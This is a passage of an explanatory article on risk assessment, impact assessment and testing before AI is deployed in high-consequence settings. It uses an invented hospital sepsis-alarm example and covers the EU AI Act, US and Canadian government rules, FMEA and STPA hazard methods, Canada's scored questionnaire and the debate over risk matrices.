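# Risk Assessment, Impact Assessment and Testing Before AI Is Used in High-Consequence Settings

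## What must be shown before an AI system is used where failure is costly

Pre-deployment assessment means finding out whether an AI system is safe enough for a particular use before an organisation starts using it that way. It includes written analysis of what could go wrong, laboratory tests, tests on past records and supervised trials. It matters most in high-consequence settings, where an error can kill or injure people, cause large financial loss, or deprive people of their liberty, rights, benefits or livelihood. Examples include driving a car, reading a scan, granting a loan and flagging a person for investigation. Canada adopted a rule requiring such assessments for its federal departments in 2019, and the European Union, the US government and several others have since written their own.

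### A hospital considers a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs, such as a fever or a fast pulse, also occur in many patients without sepsis. Suppose a hospital plans to buy a warning system that reads each patient's electronic record every few minutes, computes a score for the chance of sepsis, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold.

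In an invented example, a seller reports that its system catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of patients without sepsis. On a ward that treats 1,000 patients, 50 of whom develop sepsis, the system alerts for 40 of them and misses 10. It also alerts for 95 of the other 950 patients, so about 30% of the 135 alerts are correct. On a second ward, where only 10 patients in 1,000 develop sepsis, the same system gives 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so about 7% are correct. The share is lower because sepsis is rarer there, and nurses on that ward would have good reason to start ignoring the alerts.

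The two percentages are therefore a poor basis for a purchase. Before switching the system on, the buyer would need to know at least the following:

- Which patients the seller tested it on, and how closely they resemble this hospital's. Engineers call a difference between the cases a system was built or tested on and those it meets in use a distribution shift.
- How early the alert comes. An alert that arrives after a doctor has ordered antibiotics counts as a case caught, and helps nobody.
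- How well it works for particular groups, such as children, or patients whose doctors order fewer blood tests.
- What happens when a laboratory result is late or missing.
- How many alerts a nurse can answer in a shift, and whether staff would come to treat silence as an all-clear.
- How many cases staff already catch without the system.
- Who can change the threshold or switch the system off, and what evidence would lead them to do it.

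Some of this information has to come from the seller. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the European Union's AI Act, includes a similar list in Article 13. Once that article applies, the instructions for a system in the most strictly regulated class the Act permits must state the accuracy found in testing and the circumstances likely to change it. They must also describe the means of human oversight and, "when appropriate", the system's performance on specific groups and the input data it needs. Article 13 does not cover how this hospital's nurses respond to alerts or how well they manage without them, which only the hospital can find out.

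### The basic terms

The company that develops and supplies the alarm is the provider, and the hospital that uses it is the deployer. Each has evidence that the other lacks. The provider knows how it built and tested the system, and the deployer knows the ward's patients, staff and routines.

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as a missed case, a frozen data feed or a flood of false alarms. A risk assessment is a structured estimate of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The AI Act similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. For the first ward above, the assessment would start from ten missed cases per 1,000 patients. It would then separate the patients whom staff would have missed anyway from those who came to harm because a nurse trusted the alarm when it stayed silent, since the system added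 to the danger only for the second group.

An impact assessment is a structured account of how a planned use would affect the people subject to it, including when the system works as designed. For example, if nurses answer every alert promptly, patients without alerts may wait longer for pain relief, even though no component has failed. An assessment that begins with a list of malfunctions can easily miss this effect.

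Validation means checking whether a system does what its actual use requires, rather than whether it meets its written specification. An alarm that catches 80% of cases may meet its specification and still fail validation because its alerts come too late to change treatment. The word causes confusion because machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean the records on which they tune a model during development, and the term has the same meaning in Article 10 of the AI Act. Good results on this data therefore do not validate the system for use in a hospital.

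Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are in place. Suppose the hospital keeps its old routine of checking every patient twice a shift, and nurses find six of the ten missed cases that way. The other four are the residual risk. Someone must then decide whether four is acceptable, which depends on how many cases the hospital missed before it had the alarm. Four is a large improvement if it used to miss fifteen, but if it used to miss three, the hospital has paid for a system that made things worse.

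Harm can be physical, financial or social. Physical harm is death, injury or illness. Financial harm is loss of money, as when a trading system places bad orders or a lender's model approves loans that borrowers cannot repay. Social harm is the loss of liberty, rights, benefits or livelihood, or worse treatment of one group than another. A single system can cause all three. The sepsis alarm, for example, could cause a death, waste money on needless tests, and serve some groups of patients worse than others. Evidence of social harm is harder to collect, both before and after a system is put to use, because the harm is harder to notice. A death in hospital leaves a record that an investigator can compare with the alarm's output, but a person rejected by a hiring filter may never learn that software was involved, and the employer has no record of how that person would have done in the job.

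### Evidence as a condition of use

A prerequisite is a rule that bars an organisation from using a system until it has produced certain evidence. The organisation must therefore act first, whereas ordinarily an injured person must show, after the event, that a product or decision was faulty. Regulators used at least three versions of this idea long before AI.

The US National Environmental Policy Act, signed on 1 January 1970, requires a federal agency to describe the environmental effects of a major project before committing to it. Courts can stop a project that lacks a proper environmental impact statement. But the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the act sets a procedure and does not dictate the result, so an agency that has honestly described serious damage may still proceed.

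Medical device law sets a stricter requirement. Since 1976, the maker of a device in the highest US risk class has had to give the Food and Drug Administration reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, and the agency can refuse approval.

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and estimate losses. The agencies told banks to have each model checked by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. The bank still decides whether to use the model, and government examiners review how it made that decision.

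AI rules borrow from all of these precedents. A rule may require only a document, or it may require a result. An outside authority, an independent colleague, or the organisation that wants to use the system may judge that result.

### The main general duties

The table gives the position in early December 2026. It leaves out rules for single industries.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must do | From when |
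|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Manage risks throughout the system's life; test before sale or use | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for systems in products |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems | Assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
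| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Carry out seven minimum practices, testing and impact assessment among them | 3 April 2026 |
| Canada, Directive on Automated Decision-Making | About 97 federal institutions | Complete and publish an impact assessment before use | 1 April 2020 |
| Colorado, SB26-189 | Developers and deployers of systems that influence consequential decisions | Provide documentation, notice and human review | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
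| California, privacy regulations | Businesses under the state's privacy law | Assess risks before certain uses of personal data | 1 January 2026 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Businesses that supply or use high-impact AI | Plan risk management; make an effort to assess impacts | 22 January 2026 |

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems, which must meet safety requirements before anyone sells or uses them. Some are stand-alone systems, for which the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The others are AI systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A sepsis alarm would normally fall into this second group, provided that device law requires an outside body to assess it.

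The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must estimate how serious these are in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, add any risks that come to light once the system is in service, and adopt measures against them. In order of preference, the provider should design a risk out where technically feasible, control what it cannot design out, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. The residual risk must be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The provider must test the system before sale or first use, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. Such a threshold is an acceptance criterion, a result that a system must reach to be allowed into use.

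One paragraph of Article 9 limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. If a hospital has too few nurses to answer the system's alerts, redesigning the system may not solve the problem, and much of the risk then falls to the hospital.

Article 27 is the counterpart for deployers, but it binds only some of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, they are public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and the users of two kinds of financial system. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes the financial uses as credit rating and the assessment and pricing of risk for life and health insurance. Before first use, these deployers must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment with six parts:

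- the process in which they will use the system
- the period and frequency of use
- the groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- the arrangements for human oversight, meaning a person's power and practical ability to check, overrule or stop the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain

The deployer sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. The article does not require a favourable finding, or even a test. In this it resembles the environmental impact statement. The requirement applies only to the stand-alone branch, so a public hospital whose sepsis alarm is high-risk solely as a medical device does not have to do an assessment, while a private bank that scores loan applicants does. Critical infrastructure is also exempt. The Commission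 published a draft questionnaire for these assessments in November 2026 and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. On 24 July 2026, the EU published an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and set 2 August 2028 for systems in products. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up the national bodies responsible for checking compliance.

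If a system is on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore install a scoring model in November 2027 and run it for years without an Article 27 assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

#### The United States government

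In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets rules for the federal government's own use of AI. It was issued by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The memorandum classes AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, even if a human makes the final decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including patient diagnosis and risk assessment, so a sepsis alarm in a federal veterans' hospital would have to meet the memorandum's requirements for high-impact AI. The memorandum does not apply to private hospitals.

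The seven minimum practices are:

1. testing before deployment
2. an AI impact assessment
3. monitoring during use
4. training for the people who operate the system
5. human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable
6. human review and a chance to appeal for the people affected, where appropriate
7. a channel for feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment must compare the expected benefit with the agency's existing process, which was one of the sepsis buyer's questions. It must also include comments from an agency reviewer who took no part in development, and the signature of the official who accepts the risk. This is close to the bank supervisors' model, in which an independent colleague comments and the organisation decides. If a vendor withholds its code and data, the agency has to test the system from outside, by querying it or by giving the vendor test cases and collecting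 the results.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had these practices in place. After that date an agency must safely stop any high-impact use that does not comply, so compliance is a condition of use. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable impediment to critical operations. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the same officer certifies them. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI inside national security systems. Agencies document their own compliance, so readers cannot tell from the memorandum alone how many met the deadline.

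#### Canada

Canada has no general AI law. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a guide for companies, reports that the most ambitious attempt at one lapsed when parliament dissolved before the 2025 election. It adds that the privacy bill of June 2026 deliberately leaves AI out, apart from some duties on automated decisions. The federal government does regulate its own automated decision-making. Its directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had a year to comply, according to AGORA's archived copy, *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*.

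The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before putting a system into service. A questionnaire places the system at one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects to irreversible and perpetual ones, and the level determines the safeguards. Under the 2023 text, a qualified expert must review any system above the lowest level, and a human must make the final decision at the top two levels. A third-level system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a fourth-level system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that amendments made in June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring.

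The directive is broader than the American memorandum in some ways and narrower in others. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers software without AI if the software assists or replaces judgement in an administrative decision about a person or business. It also applies to a pilot once the outputs contribute to decisions about real clients. But it covers only administrative decisions, meaning those that affect legal rights, privileges or interests, and it does not apply to some large institutions, including the Canada Revenue Agency.

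#### Colorado, California and South Korea

Colorado's 2024 AI act included a duty to carry out impact assessments, but the law that replaced it in May 2026 drops that duty, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The new law mostly requires disclosure and gives people recourse, as summarized in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Developers must describe a system's intended uses and known limitations, deployers must tell people about the system, and a person who receives an adverse decision can request human review. The law covers decisions on access to, eligibility for or payment for things such as loans, jobs, housing and health care, which fits a lender's credit score better than a hospital's sepsis alarm.

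Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says even these duties will start on 1 January 2027 only if a lawsuit by the AI company xAI doesn't delay them. According to the legal news site LawFuel, enforcement is on hold until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI will make that request only once the state has finished its detailed rules.

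California took the opposite course. In September 2025 its privacy regulator completed regulations that require businesses to assess the risks before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to do this for uses that were already under way. South Korea's AI Basic Act requires businesses that supply or use high-impact AI to have a risk management plan and human supervision. The Act requires them only to make an effort to assess impacts, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

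### Who decides what is adequate

Several of these rules require testing, but none sets a general pass mark. The AI Act requires thresholds to be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and its Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". M-25-21 calls for testing that reflects expected real-world outcomes but sets no minimum number of cases or maximum error rate. The Canadian directive requires departments to have processes for testing data and models for unintended bias before launch, but it gives no figure either.

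The omission is reasonable because no single error rate could suit a sepsis alarm, a hiring filter and a braking system, and a figure in a statute would be slow to change. The EU leaves the detail to technical standards, which industry experts and others write in European standards bodies. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. The German engineering association VDE names EN 18228 as the standard for risk management. Such a standard can prescribe how to identify hazards and record decisions, but it is less likely to settle how many missed sepsis cases a hospital should tolerate, since that depends on the ward and on what happened there before.

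The decision then falls largely to the organisation that wants to go ahead. Most providers of stand-alone systems under the AI Act will assess their own conformity, without an outside body. Article 9 requires providers to fix the threshold before the test, which prevents them from lowering it once they have seen the results, but they can still set it low at the start. If the sepsis company chose 60% detection as its criterion and reached 62%, it would have tested against a threshold defined in advance. A regulator who thought 60% too low would have to argue that the figure was inappropriate for the system's intended purpose.

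## Risk and impact assessment on paper

A team can assess a system's risks or impacts on paper before the system works. The team needs a design or a manual, and some time with the people who do the job now. The assessment can identify dangers that have never caused harm, and it gives testers a list of things to look for. It cannot measure how often things go wrong, so its likelihood estimates come from older records, tests done elsewhere or guesses.

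### The steps of an assessment

Published methods use different names, but most contain some version of the eight steps below. The example is again the hospital considering a sepsis alarm, and its details are invented.

1. Describe the use. The team writes down which wards will have the alarm, who answers it, what that person does next, and what staff will stop doing because they have it. "A sepsis prediction model" describes a product. "Nurses on two surgical wards check the patient within 15 minutes of an alert" describes a use, and a reviewer can find out whether it is realistic.
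2. List the people affected. Patients with sepsis come to mind first. The list should also include patients who wait while a nurse answers a false alarm, and patients who have just arrived from another hospital and have little in their records for the system to read.
3. Find hazards. The team asks what could lead to harm, both when something breaks and when everything works.
4. Rate severity and likelihood. A missed case can kill, so its severity is high. The seller's figures imply ten missed cases per 1,000 patients on the first ward, but they come from other hospitals, and the team should record that next to the number.
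5. Choose safeguards. A screen that shows "no recent data" instead of a low score protects patients on a busy night. A warning in the training slides may not.
6. Judge the residual risk. The team compares the risk that remains with a limit it set earlier and with the ward's record before the alarm. It should be careful about how much credit it gives each safeguard. Nurses who find six of ten missed cases in their routine checks may find fewer once they have come to trust the alarm.
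7. Sign off. A named person with the authority to refuse accepts the remaining risk in writing.
8. Set a date for review, and list the events that would bring it forward, such as a software update or a move to a new ward.

The team will often have to go back a few steps, because a safeguard can create a new hazard. For example, if the hospital lowers the alarm's threshold to miss fewer cases, nurses will receive more false alarms.

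### Two ways of finding hazards

The third step depends most on imagination, and engineers have developed methods to make it more systematic. Two of these methods give quite different results for the same alarm. Suppose the alarm has four parts: a feed that copies readings and blood results from the patient's record, a model that computes the score, a service that sends the alert, and the nurse's phone.

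#### Failure mode and effects analysis

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst goes through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail, what would cause the failure, what would happen next and whether anyone would notice. In many versions, the analyst then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number. The ratings in this table are invented.

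| Part | How it fails | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Freezes and repeats old readings | Score stays low as the patient gets worse | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| Model | Loads the wrong threshold after an update | Fewer alerts on every ward | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |
| Alert service | Drops an alert | Nurse does not learn of the high score | 9 | 2 | 3 | 54 |
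| Phone | Shows every alert twice | Nurse loses a few seconds | 3 | 9 | 2 | 54 |

The frozen feed has the highest priority number, but the remedy is simple. The alarm can check the time of the latest reading and warn staff when it is too old. The last two rows have the same number, although a dropped alert can lead to a death and a duplicate one is a nuisance. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, objects that such ratings are only ranks, like places in a race, and that multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. Krisper adds that a hazard does not become less severe because someone can detect it. Detection does help when there is time to act, as when the service detects that nobody has opened an alert and sends it again, but it lowers the priority number just as much when there is no time.

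#### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts from control instead of parts. Its premise is that accidents can happen while every component does what its designers specified, because the components and people together fail to keep the process within safe limits. It has four stages:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as a death from untreated sepsis, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
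2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. Here the alarm prompts the nurse, the nurse checks the patient and calls a doctor, and new readings return to the alarm.
3. For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early or too late, and to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
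4. The analyst looks for the circumstances that could bring about each unsafe action.

For the action "send an alert", the third stage gives at least four hazards. The alarm may send no alert while sepsis is developing. It may send one for a patient without sepsis and draw the nurse away from someone who is sicker. It may send one after the doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Or the alert may disappear from the phone after ten minutes, while the nurse is still busy with another patient.

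In the fourth stage, analysts ask why the alarm might stay silent. Suppose the model relies heavily on blood results, and doctors order those tests mainly for patients they already think have an infection. The score then stays low for patients whose infection nobody suspects. The feed, the model, the alert service and the phone are all working to specification, so the FMEA table has no row for this hazard. An experienced FMEA team might have added "model misses a case" as a failure, but the method would not have led the team to examine when doctors order blood tests.

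The analyst asks the same questions about the nurse. Skipping a check is unsafe if the patient is getting worse, and a nurse may skip one because the alarm is silent. But the alarm can be silent either because the score is low or because data are missing. The analyst therefore requires that the screen distinguish the two cases and that nurses keep up routine checks on patients without recent blood results.

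STPA does not estimate likelihoods, so the team still has to decide which of its findings matter most. FMEA is better suited to the frozen feed, where a specific part fails in a specific way. Both methods depend on the description from the first step. If the team was told that nurses answer every alert within 15 minutes but they actually take an hour, either analysis will be based on the wrong response time.

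### Fairness Hazard Analysis in two hiring processes

Hazard analysis was first used for physical harm, but a similar procedure can work for social harm. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (Broccia, Lelii and colleagues, 2026) applies such a procedure to recruitment at two organisations. The method adapts preliminary hazard analysis, which lists possible hazards with their causes, severity and likelihood before a detailed design exists. In the adapted version, the hazards are conditions that could lead to unfair treatment.

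One organisation makes industrial machinery and employs about 2,000 people, and the other is a school of a Swiss university with about 150 staff. The researchers interviewed human resources staff at each for two hours, drew a diagram of the hiring process and had the staff correct it. Two analysts independently marked possible hazards on printed copies of the diagram. They then compared their lists, agreed on a rating and a remedy for each hazard, and took the results back to the staff.

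The ratings combine five levels of impact, from none to critical, with four levels of likelihood, from rare to systemic. "None" covers intentional, justified differences in treatment, such as rejecting applicants who lack a skill the job needs. An organisation could misuse this category to excuse a requirement that is only a preference, so the method requires analysts to record these cases too.

The analysts found 15 hazards at the manufacturer and 14 at the university. Only four of the 29 involved AI. At both organisations, AI-written recruitment material might repeat stereotypes. At the university, AI-written interview questions might be biased, and they might also favour candidates who had practised with the same language model. The other 25 hazards came from people and procedures, such as job descriptions tailored to a favoured candidate and reviewers who judge applications differently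 as they get tired. Because people reviewed the applications at both organisations, the study provides little evidence about the dangers of an automated hiring filter. It does suggest that an assessment limited to the software would miss most of the ways a hiring process can be unfair.

The two analysts' lists differed a good deal. At the manufacturer, both found seven of the 15 hazards, one analyst alone found two more, and the other alone found six. At the university, both found six of the 14 hazards. An organisation that had hired only one of them would have received a list of between 9 and 13 hazards, with no sign that anything was missing.

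The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same arithmetic gives about 17 hazards in each organisation (9 × 13 ÷ 7 and 9 × 11 ÷ 6), including about two that neither analyst found. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all hazards are equally easy to spot. The university's staff did name another concern, about informal and exceptional cases that the diagram left out.

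Three human resources professionals took part across the two organisations, and they accepted most of the findings. The university's staff rejected the claim that nobody oversees the hiring process, because one of them oversees it. The manufacturer's director thought it "super realistic" that the format of a CV could sway a reviewer, but refused to introduce a standard application form because it would feel impersonal. Broccia and colleagues did not test whether other analysts would give the same ratings, or whether the remedies made hiring fairer.

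### Canada's scored questionnaire

The Canadian government's method requires less imagination from the team. Officials answer fixed questions, and the answers produce a score. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk can add up to 169 points:

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
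| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover mitigation measures, such as consultation, checks on data quality and a way for people to challenge a decision. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, 15% comes off its raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I, 26% to 50% is Level II, 51% to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

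Suppose a department wants software to help decide benefit claims, and the project has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum of 169, which puts the project at Level III. To get the deduction, the department needs at least 62 of the 77 mitigation points, because the threshold is 80%, or 61.6 points.

| Case | Raw score | Mitigation points | Final score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
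| Just below the mitigation threshold | 90 | 61 | 90 | 53% | III |
| Just above it | 90 | 62 | 76.5 | 45% | II |
| Six risk points missing because the team did not know the answers | 84 | 61 | 84 | 50% | II |

The first and second cases differ by one mitigation point, which changes the level. At Level III, but not at Level II, the directive's 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision and the department's most senior official to approve the system. A department with 61 points therefore has a strong reason to look for one more. It has no such reason to go beyond 62, since 77 points bring the same deduction.

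The third case arises from the tool's instruction to select the lowest-scoring option when officials do not know an answer. This is strict on mitigation questions, because the project gets little or no credit for a safeguard that nobody can confirm. But on risk questions it favors teams that do not know the answer, so a team that has not checked whether its software works equally well for different groups can end up with a lower score than one that checked and found a problem.

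Adding up the points also allows a low score in one area to offset a high score in another. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions would have 52 points, or 31%, and would need at least 34 more from the other areas to rise above Level II. It would probably gain points in those areas too, but the level still depends slightly more on data than on what happens to people.

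Officials complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) calls for at least one outside expert to review systems at Levels II and III, and at least two at Level IV. The reviewers first compare the department's answers with the available evidence to confirm the level, and they should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancies. This comparison could catch the missing six points in the example. However, the department chooses the reviewers, and a Level I system does not need a review, so no outside expert has to look at the answers if unanswered questions have pushed a system down to that level.

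### The EU's rights assessment and its draft template

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the EU's AI Act has no score. Below is a shortened, invented example of how a bank that uses software to score loan applicants might fill in the six required elements.

| Element | The bank's answer |
|---|---|
| Process | The model scores applications for personal loans. Loan officers decide all those with a score below 520. |
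| Period and frequency | From January 2028, about 400 applications a day |
| People affected | All applicants, especially young adults and recent immigrants with short credit histories |
| Specific risks of harm | The model may treat a short history as a bad one. People whom the bank refuses may turn to more expensive lenders. |
| Human oversight | Officers see the main reasons for a score and can overrule it without asking a manager. |
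| Measures if harm occurs | A second officer reviews complaints within ten days. The bank suspends the model if reviews overturn more than 5% of refusals. |

These answers cover the first three steps of an assessment and part of the fifth. The six elements do not include a rating of severity or likelihood, a judgement on the residual risk, or sign-off by someone who accepts that risk. There is also no fixed review date; the bank must update the information when it "considers" that something has changed, according to the article's text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website. In similar cases, the bank can rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider. This saves work, but a provider is unlikely to know which groups apply to this bank for loans or how its loan officers behave.

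In November 2026, the European Commission published a draft template that follows the six elements and adds questions under each. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps enforce the Act, wrote the template with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. A draft notice explains who must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Deployers will have to use the final version of the template, which the Commission plans to put online as an automated form. The AI Office asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems.

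*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards, and calls for active participation in the assessments. In the bank's case, young adults and recent immigrants could describe how being refused a loan affects them, which loan officers may not know.

Another EU document, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), gives researchers applying for EU funding a more detailed method for rating harm. It is meant to be consistent with the AI Act but is not official guidance on it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates the harm to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach,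 how serious it would be and how hard it would be to remedy. The method does not convert the ratings into numbers or average them, so good privacy protection can't offset serious damage to equal treatment the way it could in a scheme that adds up points.

Mantelero also argues that data protection assessments, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data, are no substitute for a rights assessment. According to Rijo, they are supposed to cover other rights as well, but in practice do so only to a limited extent. The AI Act lets deployers build on data protection assessments. In the 2024 text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, the rights assessment "shall complement" a data protection assessment that already meets some of the same obligations.

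### What ISO/IEC 42005 adds

The Canadian questionnaire and the EU template are of little help to private companies outside their scope. In May 2025, two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42005, a guide to AI impact assessments for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. According to ISO/IEC (2025), it covers how to do and document an assessment, and when in a system's life to do one. It deals with effects on individuals and societies, and with a system's "foreseeable applications" as well as the planned one. Following the guide, the developer of a sepsis alarm would consider what happens if hospitals begin using the score to decide who gets a bed in intensive care.

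The standard also explains how to connect the assessment to an organisation's other risk management. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42005* (2025) describes the standard as a companion to ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for managing AI across an organisation. Connecting the two matters because an impact assessment that finds a serious problem achieves little if the people who control the budget and the launch date never see it. The standard gives guidance, not requirements, so a company that follows it still has to decide for itself how much harm is acceptable.

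### The dispute over risk matrices

Many organisations rate hazards with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a colour or label, typically green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. The team places each hazard in a cell and deals with those in red cells first.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper retells an example in which one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The first leak would get the lowest rating for severity, so it would be rated a medium risk and the second a high risk. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

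Better colouring can't fully solve the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains Cox's proof. Suppose that likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, and that the size of a risk is their product. Cox set three conditions:

- Every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green one.
- A gradual increase in both likelihood and severity must not jump from green to red without passing through yellow.
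- Risks of equal size should have the same colour, as far as a grid allows.

Only one three-by-three matrix satisfies them. It is green where either likelihood or severity is lowest, red where both are highest, and yellow everywhere else. Even this matrix can rate a larger risk below a smaller one. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.32 has a risk of 0.30 but is green, while a hazard with 0.35 for both has a risk of only 0.12 but is yellow. Such errors are unavoidable because risks of equal size lie along a curve and the cells have straight sides.

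The errors are worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. A two-by-two matrix might divide each scale at 0.5 and rate a hazard as low if both values fall below that line and medium if one is above it. If the likelihood and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75, a hazard with values of 0.35 and 0.40 has a risk of 0.14 and a low rating, while one with 0.10 and 0.65 has a risk of 0.065 and a medium rating. Every medium-rated hazard then has a lower risk than every low-rated one, so a team would do better by setting priorities at random than by following the matrix. Many AI systems have roughly this pattern of harm. A sepsis alarm, for example, may raise many false alarms that waste a few minutes each and miss a few cases that can be fatal.

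The categories are also open to interpretation. Carmakers rate how often a driver will be in a hazardous situation. Krisper notes that one rank in the industry's standard means "a few times a year" for most drivers, while the next means once a month or more for an average driver. A situation that arises eight times a year could fit either. In a borderline case, choosing the lower rank can halve the required development effort, which gives the company a reason to choose it.

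Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, accepts that risk matrices can mislead when inexperienced or biased people use them, but finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. In the oil industry, the operating company usually meets with its contractors and partners to gather the information, according to the trade magazine JPT. The results go into a risk register, which lists the hazards with their ratings. A matrix can bring people who know different parts of a system into the same discussion, and the register lets someone check later whether the group considered a particular hazard and what it decided to do about it.

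This is a reasonable defence of the meeting and the register, but a weaker one of the grid. Julian Talbot concedes that there is little research on benefits such as better discussion. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports online experiments with 2,699 people in which a matrix did not always convey risks better than plain text. The software company Wolters Kluwer argues that teams should spend less time debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4, and more time working out how accidents could happen and whether the safeguards would stop them.

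*A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) recommends a simple calculation with actual numbers, or openly subjective expert judgement if there is no time for one. The numbers may be poor, but other people can check and correct them. For example, if the hospital's register estimates "ten missed cases per 1,000 patients, based on the seller's tests at other hospitals", a reviewer a year later can compare that figure with the number of cases the alarm actually missed. A rating of "medium" would give the reviewer little to compare.

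## Experiments on whether impact assessments reveal harms

A hospital team that spends a day on an impact assessment will finish with a list of possible harms, but the team might have named many of them anyway if someone had asked. To measure what the assessment adds, researchers need a second list for comparison, either from similar people who did not do the assessment or from the same people before they started it.

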